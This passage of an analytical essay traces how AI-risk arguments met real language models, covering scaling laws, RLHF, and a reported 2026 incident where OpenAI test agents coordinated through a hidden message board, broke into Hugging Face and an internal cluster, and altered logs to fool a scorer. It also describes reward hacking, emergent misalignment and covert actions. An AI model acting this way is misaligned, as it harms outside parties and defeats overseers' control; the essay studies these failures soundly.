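GPT-2 was largely a bigger version of an earlier model, and OpenAI's researchers wanted to know what further increases in size would bring. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and measured their loss, the average of the penalty −ln p over many words. For a model with N weights and as much data as it can use, they found

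L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant that depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Ten times as many weights multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, a cut of about 16 percent. If the loss starts at 3, the model typically gives the right word a probability of about 5 percent. After the tenfold increase, the loss is 2.52 and the typical probability 8 percent. Doubling the number of weights cuts the loss by only 5 percent, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many.

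These returns diminish steeply, but the curve held across the whole range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and similar curves held for the amount of data and computing power. A company could therefore train some small models cheaply, extend the curve and estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying for it. A new record that falls on such a curve continues an existing trend rather than marking a discontinuity.

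However, a forecaster could know the next model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, without knowing whether it could write a working program. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements", much as a smooth curve of economic growth doesn't show which technologies people will invent.

The formula must also fail at some point, because it implies that a large enough model would have almost no loss, and nobody can perfectly predict what a writer will write next. Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their equations contradicted each other at about a trillion weights. They guessed that a model of that size might have extracted all the reliable information in written language, but warned that the figure could be ten times too high or too low.

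"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also gave advice on how to spend a growing computing budget, suggesting that "big models may be more important than big data". With ten times the computing power, a developer who followed this advice would train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI and other companies did much the same. GPT-3 and several rival models had between 175 and 530 billion weights, but their developers trained all of them on roughly 300 billion tokens.

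In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at Google's laboratory DeepMind showed that these models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, so that with ten times the computing power, each should be about 3.2 times larger. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's own Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on more than four times as much text. It outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks, and scored 67.5 percent on a well-known set of multiple-choice exam questions, over 7 points more than Gopher.

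The two teams disagreed partly because of how they set the learning rate, which determines how much the training program changes the weights at each step. Developers usually lower it as training nears its end. Kaplan's team used one timetable for all its models, so shorter runs ended before the rate had come down and looked worse than they should have. Most of its models were also much smaller than DeepMind's. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate DeepMind's work, questioned how precise some of its estimates were.

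Chinchilla is a modest example of what Bostrom called an overhang. For two years, anyone with Gopher's budget could have trained a better model that was also cheaper to run, just by making it smaller and using more data. This approach also made good text a possible bottleneck, since each increase in model size now needed a matching increase in data.

### What persuaded people about GPT-3

In May 2020, between these two papers, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The researchers wanted to find out whether a model of this size could pick up a new task from the prompt alone. They typically gave it ten to a hundred worked examples followed by a new case.

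GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition this way, 80.2 percent of three-digit ones and about a tenth of those with five digits. It was probably not retrieving memorised sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, and many of GPT-3's mistakes were the kind a child makes, such as failing to carry a one. It also used invented words correctly after seeing a definition, and solved 65 percent of a set of analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, compared with an average of 57 percent among applicants. It could not spell words backwards, and it did poorly on some tests of reading and logical inference.

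Nobody had designed GPT-3 to do arithmetic, and smaller models of the same design could hardly do it. The next largest, with 13 billion weights, got fewer than 10 percent of three-digit sums right. By Kaplan's formula, GPT-3's additional weights should have cut the loss by only about 18 percent, so a small, predictable improvement in guessing the next word came with a largely new ability.

Part of this jump comes from how researchers marked the sums, counting an answer as wrong if any digit was wrong. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a three-digit answer rises from 45 to 93 percent, the share of answers it gets entirely right rises from 9 to 80 percent. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford University argued that many apparent jumps come from such all-or-nothing marking. They were right that a finer measure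 often shows steady progress. But users usually need the whole answer to be right, so the ability may still seem to them to arrive suddenly.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, explained why predicting text might lead to general ability. A network that sees only a few sums can predict them by memorising the answers. The internet contains far too many to memorise, and a network that learns the rule for addition needs less room and makes fewer mistakes. Much writing also consists of small repeated tasks, and a network that can work out the pattern from the first few cases will predict the rest better. On this view, GPT-3 learned to learn from examples because that helped it predict the next word, and harder material would force a larger network to learn still more.

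Branwen had expected the gains from size to shrink before models got as big as GPT-3, but they had not. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train, and making it a hundred times larger would cost at most about one percent of what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. If the hypothesis was right, developers needed money, chips and text, which several companies could get, rather than the kind of missing insight that would have made Bostrom's takeoff sudden.

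Most researchers were unimpressed at first. The paper met with "no fanfare and much scoffing", according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, because the benchmark scores had risen only moderately for such an increase in size. Branwen himself doubted that many organisations would change course, let alone start an arms race.

The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* made a more careful objection. It accepted that a perfect predictor of text would have to be extremely intelligent, but argued that this was a claim about an ideal limit. People who expected the next affordable increase in size to bring a real gain in intelligence, it said, were relying on a single premise, that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. One comparison is a poor basis for a forecast. Enthusiasts gained a second in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which passed a simulated bar exam that the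 previous model had failed. But OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or how much computing power it had used, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from scaling.

### New names

People now needed a term for a model that was not built for one particular task. In August 2021 more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford, introduced "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* to mean a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of uses. The term covers models of images as well as text, and it draws attention to the risk that every product built on the same model can inherit its faults.

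The term "frontier AI" became common in 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues defined a "frontier model" as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Applying this definition requires judging how dangerous a model might be. For its summit a few months later, the British government instead defined frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced existing models, so the frontier moves whenever someone releases a better one.

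The European Union's AI Act spread the term "general-purpose AI". The 2021 draft classified systems by their intended use, such as hiring or policing. A model that could be used for either did not fit, so legislators added a separate category. A model can fall under any of these names without being smarter than a person or having goals of its own. People could therefore write about its dangers whether they accepted all the premises of Bostrom's argument or none.

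### Two ways of writing about the same models

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two coauthors asked whether language models could be too big. They called such a model a stochastic parrot because it combines words according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning themselves, and the text's fluency makes them trust it. Bender and her coauthors gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his post, "good morning", as "attack them".

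They also objected to how developers collected text. To select for quality, OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on pages from links that Reddit users had approved. About two thirds of Reddit's American users were men, and most were under thirty. A model trained on such text repeats its writers' assumptions about everyone else, and the more text developers gather, the harder it is to check. Training also uses a great deal of energy, and the people most harmed by climate change are among the least likely to benefit from the models. Google told Gebru and the other employees who had worked on the paper to withdraw it or take their names off it. Gebru left the company in December 2020 in the dispute that followed. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

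At DeepMind, Laura Weidinger and 22 colleagues compiled a broader catalogue, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). It describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from talking to something that seems human, and damage to jobs and the environment. It does not include the risk of a model seeking power for itself. The harms from talking to something that seems human recall Weizenbaum's worry about ELIZA. A well-known case came in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient.

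Alignment researchers came to language models from an older concern about superintelligence. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Zachary Kenton and five colleagues at DeepMind noted that people had paid less attention to systems that only produce text. Such a system can deceive or manipulate people into acting, though it seems harmless because it can't move anything itself. Vinge had feared that an imprisoned superintelligence would do this. Kenton and his colleagues had a similar concern about models of ordinary ability, which might learn to mislead people merely because training rewarded answers that people liked.

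The two kinds of writing rested on different ideas of what a model gains as it grows. If it only becomes a better imitator, the main danger is that people will believe or misuse it, and talk of its growing intelligence adds to that danger. If better prediction brings real competence, the model itself becomes more dangerous. Some people contributed to both kinds of writing. Weidinger, Kenton, Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Irving helped to write both DeepMind papers, and Kasirzadeh, who coauthored the catalogue, later set out the accumulative path to catastrophe.

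### ChatGPT and the statements of 2023

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released a chatbot called ChatGPT on a free public website. OpenAI had developed its model from GPT-3, with further training on human feedback, and had sold programmers access to closely related models for months. By January 2023 ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, according to a widely quoted estimate by the bank UBS. The public alarm that followed was therefore due more to easy access than to any sudden gain in ability.

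On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. More than a thousand people signed it within days, including Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. In successive sentences, the letter asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, take over all the jobs, and eventually outnumber and replace humanity. One of its footnotes lists *Stochastic Parrots* and the DeepMind catalogue alongside a book by Bostrom.

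The letter was meant to represent everyone's concerns, but it drew objections from both ends of the debate. Bender, Gebru and their coauthors replied that it focused on imaginary powerful minds and overlooked the companies responsible for harm already happening. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought its demands didn't go far enough, and in *Time* magazine he called for governments to shut down all large training runs indefinitely.

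A much shorter text followed on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published one sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. The sentence did not specify how AI might cause extinction, so people who feared a sudden takeover could sign it together with people who feared that terrorists would use a model to design a virus. The signatures are therefore evidence that many prominent people took the outcome seriously, but not that they agreed on a reason.

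Hinton and Bengio did explain their views. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, and neither had been known for warning about extinction. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In interviews, he pointed out that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models had perhaps one trillion and yet knew far more than any one person. He inferred that their learning method might be better than the brain's. Copies of a model can also share what each one learns by exchanging weights, which people can't do.

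The comparison of connections is not quite fair, because a language model is trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Hinton replied that a trained model could also learn a new task from a few examples, the ability that had made GPT-3 remarkable. His point about copies does not depend on this comparison and applies to any software that learns.

Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take only a few years or a couple of decades. He also wrote that he had found it hard to face the thought that his own work might do harm. He and Hinton had changed their minds mainly about how soon human-level AI would come, after seeing what language models could do. LeCun considered the same models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence and thought fears of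 extinction absurd.

### How the discussion changed on LessWrong

LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, had been one of the main places where people made the older argument. Researchers measured how discussion there changed after ChatGPT's release by collecting 884 posts on AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after, 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023. They read a few posts closely and used them to distinguish "abstract" risks, such as a superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips, from "tangible" ones, such as criminals who use an existing model to write malware.

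They then wrote 32 typical sentences for each kind and had a program compare every post with both sets. The share of posts closer to the tangible sentences rose from 28.5 percent before ChatGPT to 39.5 percent after it. In a stricter analysis, the researchers used only the 55 percent of posts that the program had classified more confidently, and scored each on a scale instead of assigning it to one category. The average moved towards tangible risks by 0.41 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random post from after the release would score as more tangible than a random post from before it about 61 percent of the time. GPT-4 had a smaller effect of 0.29 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant when they restricted the analysis further.

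To check the program, three people classified 40 posts and then agreed on an answer for each. The program matched 34 of those answers, or 85 percent, slightly more often than any two of the people had agreed with each other beforehand. With only 40 posts, the program's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71 to 93 percent.

The example sentences are a bigger problem. One of the sentences for the tangible category is about users getting ChatGPT to produce harmful content, so a post that treated ChatGPT as an early step towards superintelligence might score as tangible just because it used the name. Since nobody could have used the name before November 2022, some of the measured change may reflect new vocabulary. The study also covers only two years, so it can't show whether the discussion had already begun to shift after GPT-2 or GPT-3, or whether the change lasted.

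Even taken at face value, the classification puts about 60 percent of posts after ChatGPT closer to the abstract sentences, so the older fears still made up most of the discussion. Most authors wrote posts of both kinds, though this overlap nearly disappeared among the most clearly classified posts. The two categories also don't easily fit someone who studied an existing language model to learn how a future one might deceive its makers.

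## Which parts of the older argument apply to language models?

Bostrom had to reason about a machine that nobody could examine, but researchers can now check his premises one by one against what language models do. Some of the premises have held up much better than others.

### Stating human values

One early worry was that nobody could tell a machine what people want in enough detail. Yudkowsky illustrated it in 2007 with a parable, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and a genie throws her out of the building. The wish did not include her surviving, her not being burned, or many other things a human helper would have taken for granted. Soares made the same point in a 2017 talk with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, which he called "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Mickey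 Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps filling it until the room floods.

GPT-4, unlike the broom, usually did what its users meant, even when they put it badly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this should make people at MIRI more hopeful about alignment. He separated the problem of producing a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, in a form that people can consult, from the problem of making an AI system act on those judgements. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first problem, because anyone could describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome was good or bad, and generally get a sensible answer. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human welfare.

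Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied to arguments of this kind, in Barnett's summary, that they had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values and that the hard part was making it care about them. MIRI had made this distinction in its research agenda years before GPT-4, using the example that people use contraceptives even though they know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. A machine could likewise understand its makers' intentions and be unmoved by them.

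Barnett has the better case on the history of MIRI's views. He accepted that getting an AI to care about human values was a separate problem from getting it to understand them, but he collected passages in which MIRI had treated both as hard. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised the remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". An AI that learned language that late would already be almost unstoppable, so nobody could use its understanding of language to help with alignment. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

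How much Barnett's function would help depends on how people use it. Suppose a model wrongly approves one plan in every million it considers. A person who asks about ten plans has one chance in 100,000 of encountering a mistake. A powerful system that searches ten million plans for the highest score will encounter about ten mistakes, and if one of those bad plans scores higher than every good plan, the search will pick it. Writers on LessWrong had long discussed this problem under the name "edge instantiation". Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better moral judgement than people have. He is probably right for a system that answers questions or runs errands, but a system that searches harder for the best plan needs a more accurate judge.

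A year later, Barnett restated his main point more simply. He thought many people around 2015 expected developers to give an AI a specific goal, which it would follow literally, with terrible consequences. Language models mostly carry out instructions as the user intended. This describes ordinary chatbot use well, but it does not address what happens when developers train a model to get results.

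### Characters and agents

The broom pursues one goal until somebody stops it. A language model that has only been through pre-training has no such goal. In September 2022 a writer who uses the name Janus proposed thinking of such a model as a simulator. The laws of physics govern a murderer's movements, but they do not share the murderer's aims. In the same way, a network trained to continue any kind of text can continue a saint's letters or a swindler's, depending on the prompt. Bostrom had sorted possible AIs into types such as oracles, which answer questions, genies, which carry out orders, and sovereigns, which pursue an aim on their own. Janus argued that a language model is none of these, although it can imitate all of them.

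On the view that a language model simulates characters, Bostrom's claims about goals apply to those characters. A simulated schemer may seek power because schemers in books do, and it disappears when the text ends. Later training to make the model a chatbot would mostly settle it on one character, a polite and helpful assistant, and the main risk would be that an unusual prompt brings out a different one.

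The simulator view suits pre-training because pre-training rewards only accurate prediction. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for completing tasks. To train a model for long tasks, developers let it write out reasoning, run a command, read the result and carry on, perhaps for hundreds of steps. A program then checks whether the task succeeded and adjusts the weights to make the steps that led to success more likely. This strengthens whatever works, including persistence after many failures, without comparing it to anything a person wrote. A system that keeps working towards a result for days has more in common with the agent in Bostrom's argument than GPT-3 did.

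### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act on a computer. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and most of them apart from one another. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

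OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at the company for six days. Two were staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third was a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code. From 13 to 19 July agents also broke further into OpenAI's network and took control of a research cluster.

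Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the correct flag for any task, so they did not need to attack Hugging Face to get answers. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, though it also reports that many carried on for days after they had the right flag. In both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face in order to pass the test. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the extra check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

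The attack is a clear real-world case of instrumental convergence. Agents with many different tasks all sought passwords, internet access and control of other machines, because these looked useful whatever the task. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted much the same behavior from systems with almost any goal. OpenAI describes some agents that stopped reasoning about their own task and gathered access for what they called the "swarm".

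Earlier writers also predicted that a system would protect itself, but this fits these agents less well. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. METR found several that crashed or ended their own runs this way. An agent that maximised only its own score would have had no reason to do this. OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents on some tasks, and thinks they carried the habit into situations where it was inappropriate. This explanation is plausible, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

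The collective was also quite unlike the single mind Bostrom described. Agents divided up the work, and one gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others overwrote each other's files or ignored requests to wait. One agent announced that it would take a risky step unless somebody objected, and allowed about forty seconds for objections. Christiano's picture of many systems of ordinary ability slipping out of control together is closer, although these agents worked inside a test and not throughout the economy.

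The agents' messages before the attack bear on the dispute about values. Under their instructions, only the intended flaw counted, and METR reports that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused, but of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined it. The agents could make the judgement that Barnett hoped to get from a model, but most acted against it, which is roughly what one would expect from MIRI's reply.

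Their behaviour also depended a good deal on their setting, which is evidence for the simulator view. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model breaks into computers outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers use. These are the company's own figures, and even a hundredth of the original rate could matter among tens of thousands of agents. METR's evidence is also limited, because METR relied on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to analyse most of its roughly 1,300 very long transcripts.

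### What training rewards

OpenAI's explanation of why its models behaved this way begins with reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. The problem is much older than language models. About a decade ago, a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

The newer cases are more elaborate. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a weakness in the test, got hold of the original and copied it into its answer. In its written reasoning, it briefly questioned whether this was allowed and ended with "We just need solve. Fine." The copy earned a high reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely.

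Hard tasks make this worse. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at very difficult problems. It works honestly in 9,900 of them and succeeds one percent of the time, which gives 99 successes. In the other 100 it cheats without being caught, and all 100 count as successes. Cheating then accounts for one percent of the attempts but slightly more than half of the successes, and training reinforces both kinds of success equally. If a problem has no honest solution, all the successes that training reinforces come from cheating.

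OpenAI had unintentionally set some impossible tasks. According to its technical report, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a task that no model had solved as any other task. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part, because they rarely gave up and their methods became riskier as they went on.

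OpenAI reviewed records of earlier training and found that attempts to cheat, and to get around the limits of the computer environment, became more common as training proceeded. Unauthorised messages between agents were about as frequent overall, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. These records support OpenAI's account better than the attack alone could, because they show the behaviour growing during training. They do not show how much each cause contributed, and OpenAI chose which records to publish.

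The owner of Wiener's bottle factory gave the machine the wrong instruction, whereas OpenAI's agents had a clear instruction but had been rewarded in training for the wrong behavior. Language models have made it much easier for people to say what they want, but developers still have to turn that into a score, which can leave out as much as the wish to Yudkowsky's genie did. Rewarding agents for reporting that a task is broken, as OpenAI has begun to do more widely, would help. The model in the example above could then earn a reward by honestly reporting that its problem was impossible.

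Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can also affect its unrelated behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues described this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. They trained models to put security holes in computer code without telling the user, and the models then gave hostile or deceitful answers to some questions on other subjects. Those answers had earned no reward, whereas the agent that copied the hidden software learned to cheat at a task where cheating was rewarded.

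After harmful training on a narrow task, a model may answer one unrelated question badly and the next one well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why. They varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well while doing less harm elsewhere, but they found no strong example. They could predict some of the variation between questions from a model's internal activity as it read each one before the harmful training. The training also shifted this activity in fairly similar directions for the training questions and the unrelated test questions.

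These findings fit the idea that a network which has learned many characters will shift towards a worse character more readily than learn an isolated misdeed. They don't establish it, because a shift in internal activity could have other explanations. If the idea is right, developers have a further reason to remove opportunities for cheating from training. A fault that shows up in answers to ordinary questions is also easier to catch than one that appears only when a rare opportunity arises, provided testers happen to ask the right questions.

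### The warnings before the attack

Bostrom expected people to get only one chance, while Garfinkel expected smaller failures of the same kind to come first. The attack on Hugging Face was one of these smaller failures, and OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". There were also warnings before the attack, which can be put in order using OpenAI's two accounts and METR's report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
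|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training, stuck on tasks with missing files, tried to reach the internet and began to leave notes for one another | No response known |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | One team noticed, but the leaders who later handled the July outage did not grasp what the messages meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the network | Staff traced it to the hacking test and an improvised message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
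| 4–7 July | The agents' activity put a shared service out of action | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | Agents took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alarm led staff to stop the tests and to connect the agents with the attack |

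The first note came on 12 May, sixty days before the break-in on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. People at OpenAI did act in early July, but they treated the problem as a service fault. They closed the gaps they knew of and kept using a model that had trained while agents could exchange messages through the service. The model's agents found a new way to communicate the day after the tests restarted.

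None of this was a treacherous turn, because the agents stated openly in their reasoning what they were doing. OpenAI says its usual monitoring of such reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. Some agents also tried to alter the records of their actions, but METR found that they meant to deceive the automatic scorer and saw no sign that they were trying to deceive people.

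So far, clumsy failures have come before any skilful one, as people who expected gradual progress predicted. Their hope that people would learn in time has less support. OpenAI had several weaker warnings but acted on the wider problem only after its agents broke into another company. It then paused some of its training, which it might not have done after a purely theoretical argument. The next failure may be harder to recognise if training only teaches models to leave fewer traces of the behaviour instead of removing it.

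### Do abilities still jump?

Warnings are most useful if a model's abilities grow at a pace people can follow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, seemed to show that abilities often do not grow this way. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Arithmetic was one example. If dangerous skills arrived this way, a developer could train a slightly larger model and get a skill that earlier tests had given no sign of.

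Many of these jumps, like part of GPT-3's in arithmetic, come from the all-or-nothing marking that Schaeffer and his colleagues criticised. Suppose a model has to get ten words right in a row. If its accuracy on each word rises from 80 to 95 percent, and mistakes are independent of one another, its chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.80^10, or 11 percent, to 0.95^10, or 60 percent. The longer the answer, the later and steeper the rise:

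| Accuracy on each word | All of 10 words right | All of 50 words right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | about 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A researcher who looked only at fifty-word answers would see almost no improvement until per-word accuracy passed 90 percent, and then what looked like a sudden new ability. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that, on a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring methods that give no credit for near misses. Both papers studied models that are now old, but the arithmetic does not depend on the model. A developer who measures the accuracy of each step can anticipate the improvement, but must still know which skill to measure.

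Steady improvement can have large effects on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it has an even chance of completing n steps when p^n = 0.5. At 99 percent accuracy, n is about 69, and at 99.5 percent it is about 138. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can handle. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but it suggests that the length of the tasks a model can manage could grow exponentially without any sudden jump in its accuracy.

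METR has measured this length by recording how long skilled people need for a set of tasks and finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In its first results, published in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. METR cautions that its tasks are mostly programming, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that ordinary work is messier. It also notes that a model with a one-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and that its horizon is several times shorter if it must succeed 80 percent of the time. METR has few very long tasks, so its estimates for the strongest models are the least certain.

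Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. In late 2025 Epoch reported that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Two years at double the old pace would put progress two years ahead of the old trend, which is well short of the ten years of progress at once that AI Impacts required for a substantial jump. Still, anyone who had planned around the old trend would have expected slower progress than occurred.

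Both measures describe what a model can do on tests it takes alone. In July 2026 the agents at OpenAI became more dangerous as a group within hours, without being given a new model. Early on 11 July one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. METR thinks the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time, but METR did not run the experiments that would show how much cooperation helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

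## How did research agendas change?

Researchers working on agent foundations had no advanced machine to test, so they looked for results that would hold for any machine. Language models gave researchers something to experiment on. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, train two copies that differ in one respect, or record a model's internal activity while it answers. Because one model can write programs, give advice and mislead a listener, researchers can also study many problems in a single system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) had to use an imaginary cleaning robot for that.

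*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) mapped the field shortly before ChatGPT. It sorted papers into groups that cite one another and identified eight groups, with 15,197 papers in total, in which much of the work concerned safety. About 6,150 of these papers were in groups on robustness, which means making systems work reliably in unusual conditions or under attack. Most of that work dealt with adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after changes too small for a person to see. About 5,000 more papers were in groups on interpretability, and about 4,000 were in groups on reward learning. The most cited papers on robustness and interpretability were about networks that recognise images.

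### Learning from comparisons

Reward learning deals with Wiener's problem of putting the right purpose into a machine. Toner and Acharya describe it as a system learning what its objective should be as well as how to meet it. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the clip from each pair that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 of these choices, without anyone having to define a backflip in code.

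RLHF applies the same idea to language models. First, people compare two answers to the same prompt. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A lead of one point makes it 73 percent, and a lead of three points 95 percent. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high scores. Each answer earns

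r − β·ln(p_new/p_old)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of that answer before and during this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model becomes ten times as likely to give an answer, the penalty is 2.3β. Without it, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Developers soon used RLHF in nearly every chatbot. A keyword search for preprints on RLHF and closely related methods found 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Most of these papers are ordinary engineering, and many of their writers probably don't think of themselves as working on safety.

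Later methods change some of these steps. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of the human comparisons with a model's judgements, based on a written list of principles. Direct preference optimisation, from Stanford in 2023, removes the separate reward model. Under the formula above, the model's own probabilities imply a score for every answer, so developers can adjust those probabilities to fit the comparisons directly. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

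In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported using deliberative alignment to reduce covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking a rule. In their tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for another. But the models became more likely to notice that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this made them behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

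### Judging work that people cannot check

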